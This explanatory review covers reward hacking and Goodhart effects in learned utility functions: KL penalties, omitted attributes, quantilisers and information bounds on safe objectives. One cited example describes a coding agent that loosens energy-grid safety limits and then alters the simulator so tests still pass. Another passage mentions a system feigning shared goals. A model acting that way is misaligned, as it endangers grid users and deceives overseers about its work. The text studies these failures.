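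They also prove that weakening the penalty makes true utility grow without limit if true utility has no upper limit, and true utility and error are light-tailed and independent of each other. The independence condition is demanding. In one of their counterexamples, outcomes with true utilities between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other outcomes have no error. The errors average zero at every level of true utility, but they spread more widely than true utility does, so nearly all the highest scores belong to these mediocre outcomes.

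To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for sequences of text with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026, with a divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it could have missed an extreme error.

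Light-tailed errors are not enough to prevent problems, because experiments with reward models find overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true utility are not independent, and that answers with large errors tend to have features people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why current training methods work as well as they do. Capping the learned utility would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but the cap can introduce its own error. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

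### Things the function leaves out

A learned utility can also go wrong by ignoring something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where people value several attributes that compete for limited resources, but a system's objective depends on only some of them.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table uses invented starting values and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

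| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Learned utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, but the harm it does later outweighs the benefit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the utility function ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the function includes.

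Their main theorem concerns how bad this can get. It assumes that true utility and the learned utility both increase continuously with each attribute they depend on, and that the system pursues the same learned utility to its limit. It has two further conditions:

- For any level of true utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes the result either impossible or worse than that level.
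- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table the lowest value is zero, which limits the damage.

Under these conditions, optimisation eventually pushes true utility below any given level, whichever algorithm the system uses. The first condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Given some technical assumptions, this condition holds when each attribute adds less and less utility relative to the resources it takes up. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) attributes the problem to the combination of an incomplete objective and shared resources.

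The theorem applies to attributes that have no weight in the learned utility. Wrong but nonzero weights can be much less harmful. If the recommendation system gave the four attributes weights of 1.2, 1, 1 and 0.8 instead of 1 each, it would reach a true utility of 19.8 out of a possible 20.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) reach a related conclusion from the economics of employment. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several duties neglect those that are hard to measure. Wang and Huang apply this to an AI system that divides limited effort between many aspects of quality, only some of which are evaluated. They assume that the system acts as if it gave a weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to what people really want. Under this assumption, the system puts too little effort into the aspects that nobody evaluates.

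Suppose accuracy and presentation matter equally, the quality of each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only presentation. The best split is half the effort on each. With λ = 0.5, the system spends 80% of its effort on presentation and loses about 5% of the achievable value. With λ = 0.9, it spends 99% on presentation and loses about 23%.

Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows when systems use tools, because tools can interact. If each tool and each pair of tools needs its own check, 10 tools require 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050. Developers who can run only five checks per tool would complete 91% of the required checks with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. This calculation counts every aspect of quality equally, regardless of its importance.

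Much of Wang and Huang's result comes from the assumption that λ is above zero, although they present their axioms as ones that no alignment researcher should deny. A system that fully shared people's goals would have λ = 0 and neglect nothing. The model also measures losses against the best possible behaviour, and an aspect of quality can fall no lower than zero, so the model explains neglect better than catastrophe.

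### Which imperfect functions are safe to increase

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a stricter standard. They call a learned utility *unhackable* if switching to a policy with higher expected learned utility can never lower expected true utility. It is *hackable* if the two functions rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders.

Almost no imperfect function passes this test when the system has a rich set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the system can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction around at least one policy, then a learned function is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as true utility does, or if either function treats them all as equally good. This is because a policy's expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by the policy's *visit counts*, meaning how often it takes each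 action in each situation, with later visits counting for less. If two reward functions are not equivalent, some small change to the visit counts raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. In the town-planning example, adding 1 to green space and subtracting 1.5 from quiet raises the learned utility by 2 and lowers true utility by 0.5.

When the set of policies is finite, a learned utility can be imperfect but unhackable, meaning that raising it never lowers true utility. For example, three policies might have true utilities of 1, 2 and 3 and learned utilities of 1, 1 and 3. The learned utility misses the difference between the first two policies, but switching to a policy that scores higher on it never lowers true utility. Skalse and colleagues claimed that such functions always exist for finite sets. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that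 their proof used but did not state, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, changing policy can only move the counts forwards or backwards along that line, so two utility functions that both distinguish between the policies must rank them in either the same order or exactly opposite orders.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis to errors in predicting consequences. Even with a perfect utility function, a system that plans with an imperfect model of the world will almost always rank some pair of policies the wrong way round if its set of policies is large enough. Restricting the system to a finite set of policies is not guaranteed to prevent prediction errors from causing such misrankings.

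These theorems show that reversals exist, but not how large they are or whether a system will encounter them. Even a function that misjudges one trivial detail can be hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a narrower definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also adopts. The learned utility must correlate with true utility under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs only when optimising it leaves people worse off than the base policy did. By that standard, the recommendation system was reward hacking by the end of the table but not midway through it.

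### Errors that do little harm

Some errors don't matter, and a few help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies *policy gradient*, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of its model, the pressure to produce an answer more often is the answer's current probability multiplied by how far its score is above the average. An answer that wrongly gets a below-average score will generally become less common, which does no harm unless it was the best answer. Errors in the scores of very improbable answers have little effect at first.

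A wrong score can help when it stops training from favouring a mediocre answer over a better one. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer is worth 0.6 and has a probability of 60%, and the rest are worth nothing. The average is 0.37, so training pushes the mediocre answer up about 22 times as strongly as the best one. If the learned utility wrongly scores the mediocre answer as 0, training reduces its probability and moves towards the best answer immediately. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre answers can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. They also tested measures of reward-model accuracy that account for how harmful each error is. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

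Their results give limited reassurance about extreme outcomes. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single question and scores between −1 and 1, which excludes enormous errors. The protection against errors about improbable answers also weakens as training continues, because the proof requires those answers to start with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. A planner that searches directly for the highest score does not have this protection.

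The dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* contains a more general reply. One participant argues that Goodhart's law is about generalisation rather than approximation. On this view, a function that is slightly wrong everywhere is safe to maximise, and the danger comes from functions that are wildly wrong somewhere. If the learned utility is always within ε of the true utility, the system loses at most 2ε by maximising it. This is because the chosen outcome has at least as much learned utility as the truly best outcome, and the learned utility of each differs from its true utility by at most ε.

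The other participant objected that approximation can also fail. As a young man he tried to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and he ended up reading lighter books. He argued that light books were familiar to him and that page count was a bad measure of his goal. The example doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof requires accuracy everywhere and page counts were very inaccurate for light books. It does show that a learned utility can be badly wrong about familiar outcomes.

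Accuracy everywhere is also more than the system needs. The first participant points out that large errors can be harmless where both functions rate an outcome very low, since the system will not choose it anyway. What the system needs is to avoid overrating bad outcomes and to recognise at least one good one. Average accuracy on familiar outcomes establishes neither for unfamiliar ones. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, strong optimisation pushes a policy towards answers that the evaluator's training data barely covered. (How much human judgement it would take to cover them is a separate problem.)

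### Limiting how hard the system optimises

If nobody can make the learned utility accurate everywhere, designers can limit how far the system pursues it. Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* does this using a fraction q that the designers choose. The system ranks everything the base policy might do by learned utility, keeps the highest-ranked options that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

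No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most the base policy's expected harm divided by q. For example, if the base policy's expected harm is 0.000001 and q = 0.01, the limit is 0.0001. This limit holds even if the learned utility's errors favour the most harmful options. Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee. It can only choose an option it has drawn, so n draws make any option at most n times as likely.

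Quantilising also restricts what the system can achieve. In the earlier case of normal errors with the same variance as true utility, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 gains about 1.9 standard deviations of true utility over the base policy's average. Lowering q to 0.0001 raises the gain to about 2.8, but makes the limit on expected harm 100 times higher.

A KL penalty gives a weaker guarantee than a quantiliser, because KL divergence is an average over outcomes and does not limit how much more likely any single outcome becomes. The table compares the quantiliser with a policy that has the same divergence but concentrates on one outcome, which the base policy produces one time in a million.

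| Policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Chance of the one-in-a-million outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| Concentrated policy | 4.6 | More than 140,000 | 38% |

The *chi-squared divergence* in the third column takes the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages over the base policy. Because of the squaring, a huge increase in the probability of a rare outcome makes the divergence much larger.

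It also gives a guarantee for learned utilities that correlate with true utility, as Laidlaw and colleagues assume. Rescale both functions to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation, with r above zero. The learned utility is then r times the true utility plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with true utility. A new policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which gives

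rise in true utility ≥ (rise in learned utility − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)) / r.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a rise of 0.8 in learned utility guarantees a rise of at least 0.25 in true utility. A system that maximises this lower bound can always keep the base policy, for which the bound is zero, so the policy it chooses should not leave people worse off.

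The choice of what to compare also matters. Developers usually measure how much a system's actions have changed, but a small change in actions can have large consequences. A car that drives normally except for one sharp turn of the wheel may end up in oncoming traffic. Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw's team showed that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective and proposed penalising changes in how often the system reaches each state. Kwa and colleagues add that their own heavy-tail results also apply to KL divergence over states.

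All of these methods depend on the base policy, in different ways:

- A quantiliser needs a base policy with very low expected harm. To be 95% confident that harm occurs less than once in a million times, developers would need about three million trials without any, and they would have to recognise harm when they saw it.
- The favourable theorem about KL penalties needs light-tailed errors under the base policy that are independent of true utility.
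- The chi-squared guarantee needs a known correlation. If a one-in-a-million outcome has a true utility of −1,000,000, and true utility otherwise varies by about 1, a function that misses that outcome has a correlation of only about 0.001. A sample of 10,000 outcomes has a 99% chance of not including it, so the measured correlation could look excellent.

Long tasks weaken the quantiliser's guarantee further. If the system makes ten separate decisions with q = 0.01, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely. Applying the limit once to the whole plan avoids this, but then the system can only choose from the best 1% of plans.

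The same limits exclude unusual good plans along with bad ones. If the base policy would propose a brilliant plan once in a billion times, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 proposes it at most once in ten million times. Divergence penalties also penalise such a plan, because they depend on how unusual it is and not on whether it is good. With a base policy that imitates people, these methods can therefore choose better among the plans people might produce, but they will rarely find plans that people would almost never think of.

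Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine limiting what the system changes. If the system leaves every attribute omitted from the learned utility exactly as it was, and the learned utility matches true utility when those attributes are fixed, any gain in learned utility is also a gain in true utility. They acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose updating the objective as the world changes. At the start of the recommendation example, revenue and engagement add the most utility for the resources they use, so optimising them helps. Once all four attributes reach 5, the designers should stop the system or change its objective. They prove that regular updates can guarantee improvement if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Combining updates with fixed attributes can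 lead to the best possible state, given some assumptions about the shape of the utility function and the resource limit. In their model, people can see the whole state of the world at each update, including the attributes they left out of the objective, and the system does not interfere with their ability to change its objective.

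## How much human judgement a large space of outcomes requires

The number of judgements needed to learn a utility function depends mainly on how much each one reveals about outcomes that nobody has judged. If utility follows a simple pattern, a few hundred comparisons can determine the value of more outcomes than anyone could list. Learning the function is infeasible if people have to judge every outcome separately, because there are too many of them.

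### Counting what an algorithm has to learn

Suppose outcomes differ in 20 attributes, each with ten levels. A *linear* utility function multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds the results, so an algorithm has 20 numbers to learn. The value of one attribute may also depend on another, as when a park is worth more if it is quiet. Allowing for this adds a weight for each of the 190 pairs of attributes. If the function has no pattern, the algorithm has to learn a separate number for each of the 10²⁰ possible combinations.

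A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. Placing a number at one of 100 levels takes about 6.6 bits. Together, these figures give a minimum number of comparisons for each kind of function.

| Utility function | Numbers to learn | Minimum comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 | 133 |
| Linear, plus pairs of attributes | 210 | 1,395 |
| Separate number for each combination | 10²⁰ | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

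At a billion comparisons a second, the comparisons in the last row would take about 21,000 years. The first two kinds of function remain manageable with many more attributes. A function with weights for 1,000 attributes and all their pairs has 500,500 weights and needs at least about 3.3 million comparisons.

Reaching the minimum requires questions whose answers nobody can predict. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a method that tracks the region of weights consistent with the answers so far. Each new answer cuts this region along a flat boundary and rules out one side, so the best question cuts it in half. The paper uses linear functions partly because designers can build complications into the attributes, for instance by making "quiet parkland" an attribute. Designers then have to think of the right attributes in advance, because comparisons can't produce a weight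 for an attribute they left out.

### Covering the outcomes that the system will choose

Because people answer inconsistently, an algorithm has to estimate the weights statistically. For a linear function under the Bradley–Terry rule, the average squared error in predicted utility differences is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of comparisons. A function with 210 weights therefore needs about ten times as many comparisons as one with 20 to reach the same accuracy. But this average covers only pairs like those that people compared.

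The town-planning example shows how much that restriction matters. Suppose the plans that residents compare typically differ by 1 in green + quiet but by only 0.01 in green − quiet. After 10,000 comparisons, the typical error in predicted utility is about 0.15 for the familiar plan (3, 3) and about 44 for the new plan (10, −10). Reducing the second error to 1 would take about 19 million more such comparisons. If the plans also typically differed by 1 in green − quiet, about 1,900 comparisons in total would be enough.

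Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) gave the first bounds of this kind for learning rewards from human comparisons. According to Aouad and colleagues, the usual way of fitting a linear reward converges on the correct reward, but a policy trained on the fitted reward can still fail. A *pessimistic* version, which gives each option the lowest utility that is still plausible given the data, succeeds if the data satisfy a coverage condition. The new town plan's plausible utilities range from roughly −88 to 88, so a pessimistic planner rejects it and builds a familiar plan.

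The coverage condition requires, roughly, that the comparisons vary in the ways a good policy differs from its alternatives. If the best plan lies outside the data, a pessimistic planner rejects it along with the bad ones. The method also depends on utility having the assumed form. For example, if noise above some level makes homes uninhabitable, comparisons among quieter plans won't show this, and a linear model may give a narrow range around the wrong value.

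### A lower bound on the information in a safe utility function

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information about people's true utility a learned utility must contain before a very capable system can safely maximise it. In the paper's model, a designer first fixes the learned utility. The system then learns exactly how the world works and picks the policy with the highest expected learned utility. The learned utility is *consequentialist*, meaning that it depends only on outcomes and not on how the system brought them about. The model doesn't cover training a system to imitate human actions.

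They define catastrophe using two benchmarks. *Contemporary value* is the best expected true utility of a policy chosen without any information about the world or people's preferences. For instance, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. *Primordial value* is the best expected true utility from expertly pursuing an objective that has nothing to do with people's preferences. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained reward model might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold. That threshold must lie above primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and below contemporary value.

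Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective depends on the number of power outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. An agent that took random actions would struggle to get a single change accepted. The designers could forbid this trick after seeing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

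The bound depends on *attainability*. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to work. If p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, T is the threshold and B is primordial value plus half its standard deviation, then avoiding catastrophe requires

bits ≥ (1/p) × KL(Bern(T) ‖ Bern(B)).

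Bern(T) stands for a coin that lands heads with probability T, so the last factor is the divergence between two coins:

T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B)).

With T = 0.5 and B = 0.01, this is 2.33 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the learned utility must contain at least 2.33 million bits about people's true utility. Since a comparison carries at most one bit, a designer who relied on comparisons would need at least 2.33 million of them. If annotators gave the wrong answer 5% of the time, each comparison would carry at most 0.71 bits, and the minimum would rise to about 3.3 million comparisons.

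The simplest version of their proof follows the same steps as this invented example. Someone sends a friend to fetch dinner in a city with a million restaurants, without knowing which one the friend will find. No dish appears on two menus, and the sender can safely eat only 1% of the dishes. The friend takes a ranked list of dishes and orders whichever dish on the menu ranks highest. For dinner to be safe half the time, the list must rank a safe dish above everything else on the menu at half a million restaurants.

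Identifying a safe dish takes 6.6 bits. Only half of the restaurants need one, so the average is 3.3 bits per restaurant. The sender can choose which half to cover, which saves about one bit per restaurant and leaves 2.33. For a million restaurants, the bound is therefore about 2.33 million bits.

Attainability therefore matters much more than the rarity of good outcomes. Reducing B from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the requirement from 2.33 million bits to 5.6 million, while reducing attainability by the same factor of 100 raises it to 233 million. At a minute per comparison, 2.33 million comparisons would take about 19 years of full-time work, which a large company could easily pay for. With an attainability of one in a billion, the work would take 19,000 years.

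Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far greater. For the coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. A safe objective would then need to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. But the terabytes are needed to specify one particular outcome, while the bound depends on how much information it takes to identify a safe outcome, no matter which. If 1% of all possible records are safe, that takes only 6.6 bits. It would take terabytes only if safe records were so rare that nearly every detail had to be right.

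### When one judgement applies to many outcomes

The bound assumes that each outcome's true utility is independent of every other's, as in the table with 10²⁰ separate entries, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones. If the true utility were linear in 20 known attributes, with 100 possible levels for each weight, 133 bits would specify it completely, however low the attainability of any outcome. Similarly, the sender in the restaurant example could write "no shellfish", which would apply to every menu in the city.

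Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version of the bound. They divide the outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same true utility and the utilities of different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that this may not help, because if the consequences of each policy are certain, and either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, then a cell is no more attainable than a single outcome in it.

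The size of the requirement depends on that second condition. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that the system can reach at least one is then 63%, and the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to 3.7. With 10,000 outcomes in each cell, the bound is about 234 bits. The requirement is therefore enormous if whole categories of good outcomes become available or unavailable together, but small if nearly every situation offers some member of a recognisable good category.

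Many ordinary requirements seem to belong to the second case. There is probably a safe way to run the energy grid whatever state it is in, and "the safety limits stay where the engineers set them" describes a huge number of possible records. But a simple rule like this may also allow bad outcomes, especially when a capable system searches for exceptions. The two theorems do not measure how well human values divide into reliable categories, and Marklund and colleagues leave less extreme kinds of generalisation to future work.

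### Fixing the utility function in advance

The designer in the model needs so much information partly because they must plan for every situation before knowing which one will arise. If the friend could telephone from the restaurant and read out the menu, 2.33 bits would be enough instead of 2.33 million. Marklund and colleagues suggest that one way round their result is to update the objective while the system operates. The system would then have to know when to ask, which is a separate problem, and the people answering would have to recognise a safe outcome when the system described it.

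The text used to train a reward model's underlying language model also counts towards the required bits, because the designer's message in the theorem includes everything that makes the learned utility depend on the true one. If a collection of ten trillion words contained one new bit about people's values per million words, it would supply ten million bits. That is four times the requirement when attainability is one in a million, but less than 1% of it when attainability is one in a billion.

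One could instead treat the text as background knowledge and count only the comparisons that developers collect afterwards. The theorem would then no longer apply in its original form, because someone who has read the text can already predict many utilities from others. Text also describes how the world works, whereas the theorem assumes that the learned utility contains no information about the world beyond what people's preferences imply. If people write mostly about situations that can really arise, they spend fewer words on outcomes the system could never reach. Both points make the bound a poor estimate of how many comparisons a modern reward model needs. They don't show that the text contains enough information or that the model uses it. (Whether pretrained models hold reliable concepts of value is a further question.)

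### Goldilocks' law

The theorem also assumes that the system knows the world perfectly and finds the exact maximum of its learned utility. Marklund and colleagues prove that a weaker optimiser can benefit from even a very poor utility function, a result they call *Goldilocks' law*. However few bits the designer can convey, some learned utility function and some positive level of optimisation pressure give an expected true utility above contemporary value. The result requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true utility once the world is known.

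The proof starts with a random choice among those policies and a learned utility equal to a small multiple of the true one plus independent noise. It then applies slight pressure towards higher scores. The noise favours good and bad policies equally on average, while the small true component always favours good ones. Expected true utility therefore rises at a rate equal to

the multiple × the variance in true utility among the starting policies.

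Suppose two starting policies are worth 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 0.25, and the learned utility contains a tenth of the true utility. With a pressure of 0.1, the expected gain is about 0.0025.

The law guarantees that some improvement exists, but the improvement could be that small. The law also doesn't specify where the designer should stop. Its proof assumes that errors are unrelated to true utility, so a learned utility that systematically rewarded loosening safety limits could do harm from the first step. Marklund and colleagues also note that developers often freeze a system after training, and that a frozen system does not explicitly maximise a consequentialist objective. Their theorems therefore leave open whether such a system behaves as though it did.

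### A revised definition of catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) later replaced both benchmarks in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They had come to see the definition based on an unrelated objective as problematic because it depends on what a highly competent system pursuing that objective would do to its environment, which isn't obvious. The definition should not presuppose the answer to the question researchers want to use it to study.

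The new upper benchmark is *baseline value*, the expected true utility if nobody deploys the system. The lower one is *orthogonal value*, the expected true utility of a course of events that is unrelated to people's preferences and has the simplest possible description. Simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that generates the probabilities. For any η between 0 and 1, performance is *η-catastrophic* if it is at most

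η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

If a robot knocks over a vase, the outcome is slightly worse than the baseline, so it counts as catastrophic only if η is tiny. A catastrophe at η = 1 means the system has undone everything that made the world better for people than an arbitrary arrangement would be.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with the building game Minecraft. A player has spent a long time building a city and is considering deploying an AI assistant. The world has a billion blocks, each of which can be one of 440 types, and one very simple rule is to fill each block at random. The result would almost certainly contain no usable buildings, so the player's work would be gone. It would also be very unlikely to contain a city designed to horrify the player, such as one built of giant spiders for someone with a phobia. Orthogonal value is therefore well above the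 value of the worst outcome a malicious system could produce.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines full catastrophe as that worst case and partial catastrophe as any performance at or below a chosen level. It investigates when an AI system with disastrous values can pass an imperfect alignment process. Marklund and colleagues object that the main concern about misaligned AI is indifference to what people want, and that indifference should do less damage than malice.

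In a small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. Of the 7.8, about 4.1 comes from the good starting position people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would later make. Performance is 0.5-catastrophic at or below 3.9.

Because the definition uses expected performance, it does not exclude rare disasters. A system that scores 9 with 90% probability and 0 otherwise averages 8.1, which is better than baseline despite a 10% chance of destroying all the value. Ruling out even a single disaster requires a further condition on the probability of disaster. The definition also depends on the programming language. Marklund and colleagues admit that someone could construct a language in which the best possible city has the shortest description, though they consider such languages pathological.

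The revision makes little difference to the information bound. That theorem assumes that every outcome's true utility has the same distribution, and that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good. Any outcome chosen without regard to people's preferences then has the same expected utility, whether a competent system pursued it or a simple random process produced it. The two lower benchmarks are therefore equal in the theorem's model, though they may differ widely in the real world.

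### How gains grow with comparisons and optimisation

While Marklund and colleagues calculate the information needed to avoid catastrophe, Aouad and colleagues ask how much *improvement* a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the true utilities of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Each question makes a random fraction p of all answers relevant. People have made M comparisons, and K is the limit on the KL divergence from a base policy that knows nothing about true utility. Whatever method the developers use, the expected gain over the base policy is at most

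σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Each term has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given question. The data don't distinguish the other answers from average ones, so the system can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N), which grows very slowly with N. The divergence limit works similarly, since a divergence of K allows roughly as much selection as choosing the best of e^K answers.

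If p = 1 and K is large enough not to matter, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 5.2σ. A thousand times as many raise that maximum only to 6.4σ. More optimisation does not make up for missing data. With a tight limit on optimisation, such as K = 5, the gain cannot exceed 3.2σ however many comparisons people make. Aouad and colleagues recommend that the divergence limit grow with log(pM), because a lower limit wastes information and a higher one risks optimising the reward model's errors.

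They also show that developers can come reasonably close to the ceiling. Their method selects about √(2M) answers and compares every pair once. With 300,000 comparisons, it ranks 774 answers, and the best of them is about 3.2σ above average if all are relevant. As M and K grow, the guaranteed gain comes to within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. Noisy comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry rule lead to the same result, though it may take more of them to get there.

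Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a *gold model*, a fixed scoring model that stands in for true utility so that researchers can measure errors. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and its scores determined the preferences used to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The training data ranged from 600 comparisons on two questions to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 questions. For each of 128 new questions, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates. The researchers recorded the highest average gold score across the different numbers of candidates.

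For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peak scores, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The pattern was similar for larger reward models, for noisy preferences that reversed about a third of the answers, and for a second optimisation method. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so this test hardly distinguishes the two curves. It clearly shows, however, that the benefit of extra comparisons shrinks quickly.

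The experiment did not measure p. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers has a divergence of about 8, so the theory implies that with 300,000 comparisons, their number limits the gain only if p is below about 0.5%. The new questions came from the same public collection as the training questions, so the results cover familiar kinds of requests.

The fraction p plays a similar role to attainability in the information bound. If only one answer in a million is relevant to a question, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 0.06σ, because the comparisons will almost never include a relevant one. Substantial gains become possible only when the number of comparisons approaches 1/p, and after that each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

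Normally distributed utilities also make extreme outcomes rare, and the formula limits how much a system can gain but not how much harm it can do. Like the information bound, the ceiling on data holds because a judgement about one answer gives no information about another. If 20 known attributes determined the utility of every answer, a few thousand well-chosen comparisons could rank billions of unseen answers. The ranking would be reliable only if those attributes affected utility in the same way for unfamiliar answers as for the ones people compared.

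## Whether learned concepts of value hold for unfamiliar outcomes

The lower bounds on how much human judgement is needed are severe only if a judgement about one outcome reveals little about others. The main reply is that human values have structure, and that machine learning already recovers complicated structure from limited data. Programs trained on photographs produce convincing faces of people who do not exist, although nobody has written down what makes a picture look like a human face. A model that learned human values equally well might correctly rate outcomes that no person has judged.

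### Faces and fragile values

Grace (2022) uses the comparison with faces in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* to challenge a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that value is *fragile*, meaning that leaving one component out of a utility function can lose almost everything people care about. For example, a system that had every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of a single excellent moment.

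Grace replies that the example removes a component entirely. A face without a nose doesn't look like a normal face either, but programs that learn from photographs very rarely leave out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. She expects a trained model to make smaller errors, such as giving satisfaction slightly too much weight relative to joy, and says she cannot describe an error that slight that would be catastrophic.

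The recommendation system discussed earlier supports her distinction, since it lost only 1% of the achievable utility when its weights were slightly wrong and far more when attributes were omitted. But learning from data doesn't always prevent omissions. The town-planning algorithm gave quiet a weight of zero because quiet and green space never differed in its data. Similarly, a face generator trained only on people in surgical masks would not learn what noses look like.

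Grace also argues that human values are a region rather than a single point. People would probably still differ somewhat after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. A future shaped by an AI system whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, in expectation, than one shaped by other people. It therefore matters how far the system's values are from a person's and how much distance is acceptable. Limited training data can increase the distance, and so can training that produces a system with other goals that pretends to share human ones. If developers avoid the second problem, she thinks the distance is plausibly very small. Her evidence is that AI systems' versions of the things they have learned seem close to the originals, though this is evidence about typical outputs.

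### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

A face generator produces images that resemble its training photographs, whereas a planner that maximises a learned utility searches for whatever scores highest. Setting the generator's random inputs to their most probable values yields a normal face, but this tests only the generator's typical output. Imitating the planner would mean searching for the image that gets the highest score from a program that rates how face-like images are.

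When researchers adjust an image step by step to raise an image classifier's score for some category, with no other constraint, the result often looks like noise or a jumble of repeated textures, although the classifier gives that category a probability close to 1. Google's DeepDream program, which strengthens whatever patterns a classifier detects in a photograph, fills clouds with eyes and dogs' faces. The images become more recognisable if researchers also require them to resemble natural photographs. This requirement is much like penalising a policy for departing from the base policy, and both exclude anything very unfamiliar.

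A model can also make serious errors on inputs that are very close to familiar ones. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misjudges it. A simplified classifier shows why adversarial examples are easier to make when there are many dimensions. Suppose it multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. If the pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the scores of different images have a standard deviation of about 1.

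Changing every pixel by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by 15, far more than the normal variation between images. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.04, so testing the classifier on randomly altered images would miss the problem. Real images and neural networks are more complicated, but a search over outcomes with thousands of dimensions can likewise combine many small errors that would cancel out in a random sample.

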